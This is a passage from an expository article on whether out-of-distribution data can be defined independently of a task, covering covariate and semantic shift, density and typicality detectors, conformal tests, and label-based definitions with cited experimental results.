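# Whether out-of-distribution data can be defined without reference to a task

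## What out-of-distribution means and where the dispute lies

In machine learning, an input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it does not come from, or does not belong to, a reference distribution. The reference is usually the training distribution, the probability distribution from which engineers assume a system's training examples came. An input from the reference distribution is in-distribution. The distinction matters in practice because neural networks tend to work well on data like their training data and less well on other data. Engineers therefore often add a detector, a rule that flags unfamiliar inputs so that a person or a fallback procedure can take over. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) date the term "OOD detection" to 2017. Their typical example is a self-driving car, which should raise an alert and hand control to a human when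 it detects an object unlike anything in its training data and cannot make a safe decision.

Researchers agree on roughly that much. What they dispute is the word "belong".

### What training guarantees

Consider a classifier, a program that gives each image one label out of a fixed label set. This one has two labels, "cat" and "dog", and its makers trained it on daylight photographs of pets. They treat each training example, a photograph x with its correct label y, as an independent draw from one distribution P. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its average loss on those examples is small. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, set two quantities side by side:

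$$R_{emp}(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(f(x_i),y_i) \qquad\qquad R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[L(f(x),y)]$$

Here f is the classifier and L its loss. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, both quantities are error rates. The empirical risk, on the left, is an average over the n available examples. The true risk, on the right, is an average over everything P could produce, and nobody can compute it directly. With enough independent draws from P, the empirical risk approaches the true risk. The network has already adjusted to its training photographs, so its makers count its mistakes on others they held back. If it labels 970 of 1,000 held-back daylight photographs correctly, they can use sampling theory to estimate that its long-run accuracy on such photographs is between about 96 and 98 percent.

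That inference covers further samples from P and nothing else. Suppose the images now come from another distribution, Q. The error rate becomes

$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\big[R_Q(f)-R_P(f)\big]$$

and the held-back photographs carry no information about the bracket unless someone adds an assumption about how Q resembles P. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives this extra term as the reason why OOD risk depends on deployment as well as on training. The term can be very large. Two classifiers could agree on every daylight photograph of a cat or dog and disagree on every night photograph. Their true risk under P would be identical, no amount of daylight data would separate them, and at night exactly one of them would be wrong each time. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, conclude that researchers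 have to restrict the types and degrees of shift they consider, since no model can generalize to test data with no resemblance at all to its training data.

Even within P, the guarantee holds only on average. A classifier with 97 percent accuracy mislabels three in every hundred daylight pets, and those inputs need not be unusual.

### Five inputs and two kinds of shift

Once in use, the classifier receives five images: a night photograph of a cat, a cartoon dog, a wolf, an airplane, and an ordinary daylight photograph of a cat that it mislabels as "dog". People disagree about which of these are OOD, but the vocabulary for how they differ from the training photographs is fairly standard.

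Covariate shift is a change in what the inputs look like that leaves their correct labels unchanged. In the notation of Tamang and colleagues, the distribution of images P(X) changes between training and test, while P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. The night cat and the cartoon dog are both examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, mention the changes from natural images to cartoons and from handwritten to typed characters. Mukhoti (2023), in *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out of Distribution Detection*, calls covariate shift "distribution shift", a phrase that most other authors use for every kind of change.

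In a semantic shift, the correct label for new inputs is not in the label set. For example, a classifier with only the labels "cat" and "dog" has to give the airplane one of them. Li and colleagues point out that it may do so with confidence if the airplane has some of the features that separate cats from dogs. They call a semantic shift "near" when the new inputs resemble the old classes and "far" when they do not, so the wolf would be near and the airplane far. But many zoologists class the dog as a subspecies of the wolf, so whether "dog" is a wrong label for a wolf depends on what the makers of the classifier meant by the word.

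Researchers agree more on the idea of semantic shift than on its formula. Yang and colleagues write it as a change in P(Y), the overall frequency of labels, and Tamang and colleagues as a change in P(Y|X). The verbal definition, the appearance of new classes, is safer because both formulas, taken literally, also cover other changes. For example, a rise in the share of cats from one half to two thirds changes P(Y) without adding a label, and relabeling the same photographs changes P(Y|X).

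The daylight cat with the wrong label involves no shift at all. It may have come from P exactly as the training photographs did.

The definitions of covariate and semantic shift both refer to correct labels. An engineer given two piles of images without knowing their intended use might well establish that the piles differ, but could not tell whether the difference was covariate or semantic. This does not yet show that OOD itself depends on labels, because someone can hold that both kinds of shift make an input OOD and that labels are needed only to tell the kinds apart.

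### How a detector works

A detector computes a score for each input and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Li and colleagues describe two common ways to get this score from a trained classifier. The first uses the network's output, which is one raw number per label. The softmax function turns these into positive numbers that sum to one, and the detector treats a low maximum as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The second uses the features, the internal numbers the network computes just before its output. The detector measures how far an input's features are from the nearest class average, often with the Mahalanobis distance, which scales each direction by how much the features normally vary along it.

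The two methods can fail on different inputs. If the network classifies the airplane as a dog with a softmax value of 0.98, an output-based detector does not flag it. The detector may flag a blurred daylight photo of a cat with a value of 0.55.

At any given threshold, a detector's false-alarm rate is the share of in-distribution inputs that it flags, and its power is the share of inputs from some other distribution that it flags. Setting the false-alarm rate requires only samples from P. The makers of the cat-and-dog classifier, for example, could choose a threshold that flags 5 percent of their held-back daylight photographs. Power is undefined until someone specifies the other distribution. The same detector might flag nine in ten airplanes, half of the night photographs and hardly any wolves.

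The terms come from statistical testing. *TSRE* (2025), a paper that proposes a detection method, formulates OOD detection as a test on a single sample, where the null hypothesis is that the input belongs to the training distribution and the alternative is that it does not. Two things about this formulation matter for the dispute. The alternative hypothesis does not specify a particular Q, and "belongs" still needs a definition because a probability distribution is not a set with members. A single image could have come from many different distributions, some very unlike each other.

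Researchers mostly compare detectors using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which does not require fixing a threshold. The curve plots power against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that the detector ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution input, so 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance. Li and colleagues trained a small network on three classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) from CIFAR-10, a standard image dataset, and tested whether a Mahalanobis detector on that network could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance. The network had not learned the features that distinguish dogs from cats, because separating its three training classes did not require them.

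Many papers count in-distribution inputs as the positive class, as Yang and colleagues do, so a "false positive" is an OOD input that the detector accepts as in-distribution. The common metric "false positive rate at 95 percent true positive rate" is therefore one minus the power at a 5 percent false-alarm rate.

Computing either power or AUROC requires test images that are already labeled as in-distribution or OOD. A detector that flags the image of the cat at night is right if that image is labeled OOD and wrong if it is not. Disagreement about what OOD means therefore leads to disagreement about which detectors are good.

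### Difference in distribution, and what Farquhar and Gal object to

Under the most common definition, data are OOD whenever their distribution differs from P. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) accordingly counts every generalization problem that is not in-distribution as an OOD problem. Tamang and colleagues write the definition as an inequality between the training and test distributions. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls a difference between training and deployment conditions the established meaning of "OOD", but cautions that the label alone does not identify what changed.

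In *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, Farquhar and Gal (2022) criticise this definition, which they call "difference-in-distribution". They argue that researchers use "OOD" ambiguously, and so may believe they have made progress on OOD data without realising that the progress holds only in limited cases. They instead distinguish four types of OOD data: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions. They fit existing datasets, evaluations and techniques into this scheme, and supply a template that researchers can use to state the scope of the shift they have considered.

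The single definition covers very different cases. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a batch of daylight photographs with slightly more cats than the training set comes from a distribution other than P, and so does a batch of night photographs or a batch of airplanes. The inequality holds in every case but doesn't show how large the difference is or what kind it is. Someone whose method copes with the extra cats could truthfully report success on OOD data, but the report would be useless to a person worried about airplanes. Li and colleagues cite Farquhar and Gal among the critics who hold that detection might need tailoring to specific shifts. Their own objection is broader, since they think the usual detectors are designed to answer the wrong question whatever the shift.

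Earlier papers had also noted the lack of a definition. In *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018) wrote that without a standard problem definition or an exhaustive evaluation, it was unclear whether anyone could rely on the new detectors. *p-DkNN* (2022), which presents another detector, calls the precise definition "elusive". Clean training samples are clearly in-distribution, and inputs from a task with no overlap are clearly out-of-distribution. The difficulty is with shifted inputs that one might still want a classifier to handle, where authors draw the boundary in different places.

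Researchers have not settled on one usage since. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026), a study of how image networks organise concepts, uses OOD "in a strictly semantic sense". Its OOD test images are microscopy pictures and rangoli, a South Asian decorative art, because neither is a class in ImageNet, the photograph collection that defines the networks' labels. A night photograph of a cat is not OOD in this sense, but it is under the reinforcement-learning taxonomy published the same year. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision systems for landing aircraft, gives the textbook definition but acknowledges that in practice the term covers "a continuum of interpretations".

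### Three questions and four views

A good deal of this is easier to follow if one keeps three questions apart.

Everyone in the dispute agrees that data is OOD only relative to a reference distribution. The daylight photograph of a cat, which is ordinary in this example, would be a very strange input to a network trained on chest X-rays.

Most of the argument is about whether, once the reference is fixed, what counts as out-of-distribution also depends on something else, such as the labels, the particular model, or the use. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) concludes from experiments with an outlier detector that data can be "in-task" for a model without being in-distribution for its training set. This treats the two properties as separate, so the cartoon dog could be out-of-distribution and still in-task. Anyone who thinks the definition does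 depend on something else will object that the task was already part of what "in-distribution" meant.

One question is whether a person must choose the reference. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, hold that tasks are never inherent in data and that humans always define them. They imagine a dataset in which shape and colour vary together perfectly, so a classifier could rely on either. Users might want a shape classifier today and a colour classifier next year, and the data would be the same in both cases. Their example is about tasks, and extending it to distributions takes a further argument, but the same worry arises there. The training photographs might be a sample of pets in daylight, or of pets in front of one camera in one month, and the photographs alone do not obviously determine which. Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting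 Semantic Anomalies*, argue that the distinctions of practical interest are semantic ones "for a specified context", which means someone has to specify the context.

The answer to one question does not determine the answer to the next. For example, someone can hold that P alone determines what is OOD while accepting that a person had to choose P. Someone else can hold that the model's mistakes determine what is OOD, and that these mistakes are matters of fact once the correct labels are known.

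There are four positions on the second question. On the distribution view, an input is OOD when it does not come from P, regardless of the labels, model or purpose. On the label view, which Yang and colleagues adopt for most machine-learning tasks, an input is OOD when its correct label is outside the label set.

On the error view, the inputs to flag are those that the particular model gets wrong, which lie outside its "model scope", the set of inputs it gets right. Guerin et al. (2022) argue for this view in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, where they discuss runtime monitors, the programs that watch a model while it operates. They would judge a monitor by how well it discards incorrect predictions, and they propose this more as a replacement for the OOD framework than as an interpretation of the term.

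On the deployment view, an input is OOD when it falls outside the system's intended purpose and operating conditions. Safety engineers call the stated conditions the operational design domain. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) takes its bounds from this domain, but allows that an input inside it can still be OOD for the model, such as a traffic sign the model failed to learn.

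## The view that the training distribution alone decides

On the distribution view, what a system is supposed to do with an input makes no difference to whether the input is OOD.

### The case for leaving the task out

Training data often exists before anyone has decided how to use it. The owner of 50,000 daylight photographs of pets might train a cat-and-dog classifier this year, a breed classifier next year, and later a model that estimates an animal's weight. Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Forte* that errors on inputs that P does not produce add nothing to the training loss, so all three models could be unreliable on those inputs. A single detector fitted to the unlabeled photographs could therefore screen inputs for all three. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, describes density models as well suited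 to rejecting novel inputs separately from the predictor.

The other main argument comes from engineers who monitored machines. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, dealt with fault monitoring where prior knowledge and training data cover only some of the possible classes. Engineers can't collect examples of faults they haven't thought of, but a model of the data they already have can flag inputs that depart from it, even if no one has described the fault. Smyth therefore paired a classifier for the known classes with a model of the input density. *Detecting Novel Classes with Applications to Fault Diagnosis* reports that, on a NASA fault-diagnosis task, a model built from density estimates could identify data from classes absent from its training.

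For the pet photographs, an unforeseen fault might be condensation on the lens. The fault adds no new label, because the animals are still cats and dogs, but the owner would want to know about it even if the classifier gets the first misty pictures right.

Defining OOD separately from the model's errors also makes it possible to study how the two are related. *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (Bishop, 1994) investigated how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of a network's output, using a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. If "OOD" meant "the network gets it wrong", networks would do badly on OOD inputs by definition, and an engineer could not use novelty as a warning of errors.

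### Flagging low density

The oldest version of the view flags an input when its density under P is too low:

$$\text{flag } x \text{ if } p(x)<\lambda$$

The engineer sets the threshold λ by choosing an acceptable false-alarm rate, α. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) defines level sets as the regions where the density exceeds some value, and takes the smallest one that holds a share 1 − α of the probability. For a standard Gaussian in one dimension and α = 0.05, that region runs from −1.96 to 1.96, and λ is about 0.058. The region can have more than one piece. If the density had one hump for cats and another for dogs, the rule could also flag points in the valley between them, even though those points may be close to the average of all the data.

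Why should low density be the thing to look for? Bishop's argument was that it gives the best decision under one assumption about the unwanted inputs. Suppose that a share π of all inputs comes from an unknown source whose density has the same value c everywhere in the input space. By Bayes' rule, an input is more likely to have come from the unknown source than from P exactly when

$$\pi c>(1-\pi)\,p(x), \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p(x)<\frac{\pi c}{1-\pi}$$

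which is a density threshold. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) notes that many classic methods make this assumption implicitly, and describes it as an uninformed prior. So even the simplest rule that uses "only P" contains a picture of what the unwanted inputs look like. Someone who holds the distribution view can answer that a uniform picture is the natural one when you know nothing. The difficulty with that answer is that a source that is uniform in one set of coordinates is not uniform in another, because density depends on how one measures volume. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends density thresholds on the ground that there are representations in which they give the best possible AUROC, namely those where the OOD data are uniform.

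*Label Smoothed Embedding Hypothesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) uses a stricter definition, counting an example as OOD only when P cannot produce it, that is, when its density is zero. The paper proves that a detector based on the distance to the k-th nearest training point, with a suitable threshold, flags every such example. The detector also flags some in-distribution examples, but only in regions of low density.

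The definition in Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark for OOD detectors, is close to this. Zhang and colleagues wrote that they could find no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work, including the founding papers, and offered one. Write p and q for the densities of P and of another distribution Q over pairs of an input x and a label y. Then Q is OOD with respect to P if for every δ between 0 and 1 there is a region D such that

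$$\iint_D q(x,y)\,dx\,dy>\delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad \iint_D p(x,y)\,dx\,dy<\varepsilon \ \text{ for every } \varepsilon>0$$

The same region has to satisfy the second condition for every ε, so P must give it probability zero. Since δ can be arbitrarily close to 1, Q must put essentially all its probability where P puts none. The paper's example is a car image, which is OOD for a dataset of animals because a car and its label have zero density under the dataset's distribution.

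This condition is so demanding that even two Gaussians whose means lie a thousand standard deviations apart do not meet it, because each gives every interval some positive probability. No one can confirm it from samples, either. A set of 50,000 pet photographs with no wolves could easily come from a source that produces one wolf in every 100,000 photographs.

The label y in the formula also matters. Suppose Q consists of the same photographs as P but with the labels "cat" and "dog" exchanged. The two distributions over pairs do not overlap, so Q is OOD by the definition, yet no detector given only the images could tell them apart. A pure distribution view has to drop y and compare the inputs alone. A collection of cartoon dogs would then be OOD for the daylight photographs, since the two have no images in common, and it would also be OOD with y included. But Zhang and colleagues treat images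 with a covariate shift as in-distribution in their benchmark, on the ground that a blurry dog is still a dog, so their practice fits the label view even though their formula fits the distribution view.

### House numbers that looked more normal than the training data

Applying a density threshold requires an estimate of p(x), which is hard to get for images. Deep generative models, networks that learn to produce new images like those they were trained on, seemed to provide one because several kinds can also compute or approximate a density for any image.

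Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a normalizing flow. Glow uses an invertible function to turn an image into a set of numbers that should follow a Gaussian. It calculates the image's density from the density of those numbers and how much the function stretches volume. The researchers trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of subjects such as frogs, horses and trucks, then tested it on SVHN, which contains house numbers from street photographs. Glow gave the house numbers higher densities than held-out CIFAR-10 images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 images 3.464, where a lower value means a higher density. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which corresponds to a density ratio almost a thousand digits long.

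A density threshold would therefore have flagged CIFAR-10's frogs and trucks before SVHN's house numbers. The whole distribution of SVHN scores was shifted toward higher values, not just the scores of a few odd images. The same result appeared with PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, which are generative models that work differently from Glow, and with other pairs of datasets. For example, a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher densities to handwritten digits than to clothing. But a Glow model trained on SVHN did not give higher densities to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images.

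The same failure occurs without a neural network. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, fitted an ordinary multivariate Gaussian to the pixels of CIFAR-10. Its density scored an AUROC of 0.02 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, meaning that it almost always gave the house numbers the higher density.

### The typical set

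In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed the explanation that a high-dimensional distribution may practically never produce the points where its density is highest.

A sample from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions consists of 1,000 independent numbers, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The density at distance r from the origin is proportional to $e^{-r^2/2}$, so it peaks at the origin. But r² is the sum of 1,000 squares that average 1 each, so it is close to 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 45. Samples therefore lie near r = √1000 ≈ 31.6, nearly all of them between 29.5 and 33.7. The density at the origin is $e^{500}$ times the density at radius 31.6, but the region near the origin has so little volume that in practice no sample lands there. Nalisnick and colleagues give the example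 of a Gaussian over images, centered on a uniformly gray one. The gray image has the highest density, but samples look nothing like it.

Their remedy is to ask whether the log-density of an input is close to the average, and to flag it when it is too high as well as when it is too low. For a single input, the typical set consists of all x for which

$$\big|-\log p(x)-H\big|\le\varepsilon, \qquad H=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\,[-\log p(x)]$$

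where H is the entropy of P. For the Gaussian in d dimensions the condition becomes $\tfrac12|d-r^2|\le\varepsilon$, which describes a shell around radius √d. With a trained model they estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images, and set ε from held-back images so that few in-distribution inputs fall outside. They apply the test to batches, replacing −log p(x) with its average over the batch.

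This solved much of the problem. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42 percent of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, but only about 1 percent of CIFAR-10 batches. The test did poorly in other cases. It flagged only about 20 percent of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of other everyday objects. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the log-densities of the CIFAR images peaked at almost the same value as those of the faces, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR images without also rejecting the faces.

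The reason is that the test reduces an image to a single number. In the 1,000-dimensional Gaussian, the point whose coordinates are all exactly 1 lies at radius 31.6, in the middle of the typical set, but nobody would believe that its coordinates were 1,000 random draws. Wang and colleagues construct a similar example in which the same two numbers repeat throughout.

Li and colleagues object more broadly that a better model of P often does not make a better detector, although one would expect it to if P alone decides. They took a Gaussian model that fitted its training data well and gradually made the fit worse by moving the model's covariance towards the identity matrix. Detection improved at every step. In a toy example with one adjustable parameter μ, the model matches the true distribution exactly when μ is 0, but detection is best in the limit as μ goes to minus infinity.

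This is strong evidence against using likelihood as the score, but weaker evidence against the distribution view as a whole. The toy detector does well with an absurd μ because the unwanted data in the example happen to lie where that choice helps, and someone who didn't know where they lay would have no reason to choose it. Still, the result removes one attraction of the view, the expectation that progress in generative modeling would also improve detection. Some researchers attribute the original failure to errors in the models' density estimates rather than to typicality.

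### Testing whether an input came from P

Density thresholds and typical sets both define a region and classify everything outside it as OOD. Another approach defines OOD by an input's source, so a score is only evidence about whether the input came from the training distribution P.

The two definitions disagree about two kinds of input. If a threshold keeps 95 percent of the probability, the other 5 percent of genuine draws from P are out-of-distribution (OOD) by definition, whereas under the hypothesis test they are false alarms. An input from another source may also fall well inside the region that the threshold keeps. Ganguly and colleagues, for example, aimed to detect photorealistic pictures made by image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A sufficiently realistic generated picture of a cat would be in-distribution by any rule about regions, but it is still OOD by origin, whether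 or not a test can detect it.

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to turn almost any score into a valid test. The engineer fits a score s on one part of the data, with higher values for stranger inputs, and computes it for n further inputs from P, the calibration set. The conformal p-value of a new input x is

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:\ s(x_i)\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

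Suppose nine of 999 calibration photographs have scores at least as extreme as the new photograph's. Then p = (1 + 9)/1000 = 0.01. If the new photograph also came from P, its score is equally likely to hold any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is among the ten most extreme is 10 in 1,000. An engineer who flags every input with p ≤ 0.01 will on average flag at most 1 percent of in-distribution inputs. *ConfHit* (2026), which builds on this method in work on generating molecules and other designs, restates the requirement that the calibration inputs and the new input be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from P satisfy this.

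The guarantee requires no knowledge of the shape of P, no labels, and no assumption that the score is good. An engineer could use the brightness of the top left pixel as the score and the false-alarm rate would still be correct. But the test would have less power to detect out-of-distribution inputs, and the guarantee does not cover power. A p-value of 0.01 means that about 1 percent of in-distribution inputs, or 100 in 10,000 ordinary photographs, would have a p-value that low. It does not mean that the input has a 1 percent chance of being in-distribution.

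Bates and colleagues point out that the guarantee is an average over calibration sets, while a company usually has only one. With 999 calibration inputs and a nominal false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the long-run rate for a particular set will usually be between 0.5 and 1.7 percent. They construct adjusted p-values that hold for a chosen proportion of calibration sets, though this sometimes reduces power. They also warn against carelessly combining the ordinary p-values. If an engineer tests three new inputs for every calibration input and pools the p-values with Fisher's method, a standard way to combine them, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 percent becomes 20.5 percent in large samples, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

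Some departures from P, such as a higher share of cats, are visible only across many inputs. Batch methods exist for this reason. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) presents one, but it still describes likelihood-based scoring as a central approach to detection without labels.

### Signal in the Noise

A goodness-of-fit test usually needs a fairly large sample, but a detector gets one image at a time. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, treat one image as a large sample. They train a continuous normalizing flow, a network that gradually turns Gaussian noise into images and can run in reverse. If the flow is perfect, running it in reverse on an image from P yields 3,072 numbers that behave like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, while an image from another distribution should yield numbers that don't.

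The method, called SITN, checks two properties of those numbers. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far their histogram departs from a bell curve. The other statistic detects patterns by dividing the spread of the numbers' frequency spectrum by its average. This ratio is 1 for pure noise and rises when neighboring numbers resemble each other or a pattern repeats. SITN ranks each statistic among its values for held-out images from P and takes the higher rank as the score. The point whose coordinates all equal 1 would fail the bell-curve check, even though it lies in the typical set.

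Bomatter and colleagues compared it with a likelihood threshold and a single-image version of the typicality test, using the same flow for all three. The values are AUROCs.

| Training data | Other data | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
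| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption (average) | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

This is encouraging for the distribution view. The method uses no labels and no examples of OOD data, and it largely removes the failure on house numbers that made likelihood look unworkable. It also detects many changes that nobody would list in advance, such as snow (0.96) and compression artifacts (0.97), but it is much weaker on fog (0.64) and altered contrast (0.60). Its score of 0.671 for celebrity faces against CIFAR-10 is poor for two datasets that no person would confuse.

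Some of the false alarms occur because the flow does not turn large patches of plain background into proper noise, even in CIFAR-10 images, so the bell-curve check flags them. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's architecture is the cause.

Bomatter and colleagues describe their control of false alarms as strict, and on CIFAR-10 test images the measured rates were close to the nominal ones. However, the bound they prove is looser, because it adds two error terms to the nominal rate. With 5,000 calibration images, the size of their CIFAR-10 validation set, those terms total about 0.15 at 95 percent confidence, so a nominal 5 percent rate has a proven upper limit near 20 percent. This is mostly a weakness of the proof, because SITN ranks its final score against held-back images much as a conformal test does, and a conformal p-value on the same score would keep the average false-alarm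 rate at its nominal level. They state that they cannot control misses without assumptions about how the OOD data relate to P.

It is also unclear what success on these datasets measures. Wang and colleagues, whose earlier test looked for leftover correlations between pixels, found that a simple linear version reached 0.95 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They concluded that the usual benchmarks do not necessarily test whether a model has captured the content of images. Bomatter and colleagues cite an earlier detector that separated CIFAR-10 from CelebA with an AUROC of 0.999 when the experimenters enlarged the lower-resolution images, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones instead. It had been detecting the blur that enlargement causes. On the distribution view that was a correct detection, since blurred images do come from a different distribution, but hardly anyone would want a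 detector for that purpose.

### The five inputs

If P is the source of the daylight photographs of pets, the night cat and the cartoon dog are both OOD, since P produces neither. The classifier may well label the night cat correctly, in which case the alarm wastes someone's time. A defender of the view would reply that the alarm means that the accuracy the makers measured on daylight photographs does not apply to the picture, not that the label is wrong.

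The versions of the view classify the wolf differently. It is OOD by origin, because P contains only pets. But a wolf photographed in daylight can look much like a husky, and if P includes huskies, the picture may lie well inside both the high-density region and the typical set, where a test would have little chance of detecting it.

The airplane may be harder to detect than one might expect. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Bomatter and colleagues, the images with the highest likelihood were simple ones with plain backgrounds, so a density threshold might well accept an airplane against a clear sky as a normal pet image. A typicality test could flag the airplane for its high density, and SITN could flag it for its plain background, but either might also flag a white cat in front of a white wall.

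The mislabeled daylight cat came from P, so it is in-distribution. Some of the classifier's mistakes on daylight pets will involve unusual photographs that a detector flags anyway. When the photograph is ordinary, a detector built from P alone has no basis for flagging it.

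## The view that the set of labels decides

On the label view, an input is OOD when its correct label is not one the system can give, so the airplane is OOD for the cat-and-dog classifier. The night cat, the cartoon dog and the mislabeled daylight cat are in-distribution because the correct label for each is "cat" or "dog".

Most research on image classification uses this definition. In their survey, Yang and colleagues ask that "distribution" be "well-defined according to the application in the target". For most tasks they take it to mean the distribution of labels, and they write the shift as P(Y) ≠ P′(Y), where P′ is the distribution at test time. To exclude a mere change in the share of cats, the definition needs a condition that they add in words: OOD samples should share no labels with the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, put it into a formula:

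$$Y_{train}\cap Y_{test}=\emptyset$$

The definition is still standard in more recent surveys. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the aim as detecting samples outside the "training category space".

### Why a new class counts and new lighting does not

Suppose every input from Q belongs to a class outside the label set. Then every classifier f with those labels gets every input wrong, so its error rate R_Q(f) is 1. More training data of the same kind or a larger network would not help. The makers can only add a label or let the system decline to answer. For night photographs of cats, whose label is in the set, R_Q(f) can instead be anything from 0 to 1, depending on f. Under the label view, the out-of-distribution inputs are therefore the ones on which failure is certain before anyone trains a classifier.

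The other half of the case concerns inputs that a detector should not flag. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* that treating a change of appearance as OOD contradicts the main goal of machine learning, which is to generalize beyond the training data. One of their examples is a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays and was trained on images from a single source. Other hospitals use different machines, so on the distribution view a detector would be correct to flag every X-ray from a new hospital, but doing so would make the system useless there.

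The survey makes exceptions for game-playing agents not designed to transfer and for high-risk or privacy-sensitive uses. In these cases, "distribution" should mean the distribution of inputs, so that the model refuses anything that deviates from its training data. The survey's examples include medical image classification. Yet the full-spectrum paper, by three of the survey's four authors, counts X-rays from new hospitals as in-distribution. Both positions are reasonable, but the label set is the same in each, so something else must decide between them, presumably how much caution the users want.

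### One set of photographs, two label sets

Two classifiers can be trained on the daylight photographs of pets, one with the labels "cat" and "dog" and the other with "feline" and "canine". Both label sets divide the photographs in the same way, so if the two training runs start from the same random numbers, they produce networks with identical parameters. But if "dog" means the domestic animal, a wolf is OOD for the first classifier and in-distribution for the second.

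A detector that computes its score from the training images and the network must give the wolf the same score whether the class is labelled "dog" or "canine", so at any fixed threshold it is right under one label and wrong under the other. On the label view, then, deciding what is OOD requires knowing what the labels mean, in addition to having the images and the network. A defender of the distribution view will find this absurd, since neither the wolf nor the training data has changed. A defender of the label view can reply that the wolf is a canine but not a dog, and that users of a classifier care whether its answers are true.

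The ImageNet-OOD paper describes the same problem with a classifier for dogs and vehicles. Its training data would fit the labels "animal" and "vehicle" just as well, so it is unclear whether a cat is OOD. The paper calls such a case a "semantically-grounded covariate shift".

Other pairs of label sets divide the same images differently, and then the networks differ too. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, a paper whose current version cites work from 2026, study what this does to detection. In their simplest model each class is a Gaussian cloud around a center μᵢ, and all the clouds have the same shape. They define the semantic difference space as the directions in which the centers differ:

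$$S=\mathrm{span}\{\mu_1-\mu_2,\ \ldots,\ \mu_{k-1}-\mu_k\}$$

With two classes, S is the line from the cat center to the dog center, and with k classes it has at most k − 1 dimensions. They prove that, under mild assumptions about training, a linear classifier comes to respond only to differences within S. If a new class is shifted from the cats only in directions perpendicular to the line, the classifier's outputs have the same distribution for both, and a detector that relies on those outputs cannot separate them. Their version for nonlinear networks needs stronger assumptions, and they describe it as a conceptual extension rather than a full account of how deep networks train.

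They tested the idea on DomainNet, a collection of images of the same objects in six styles. They trained one network to identify the object, out of 300, and another to identify the style, out of five, using the same images. They then used AUROC to measure how well each network's largest softmax value picked out new objects in the known styles, and known objects in a new style. They trained separately for each new style.

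| New images | Network trained to name objects | Network trained to name styles |
|---|---|---|
| New objects | 0.751 | 0.514 |
| New style: Quickdraw (rough sketches) | 0.804 | 0.948 |
| New style: Infograph | 0.762 | 0.824 |
| New style: Clipart | 0.530 | 0.845 |

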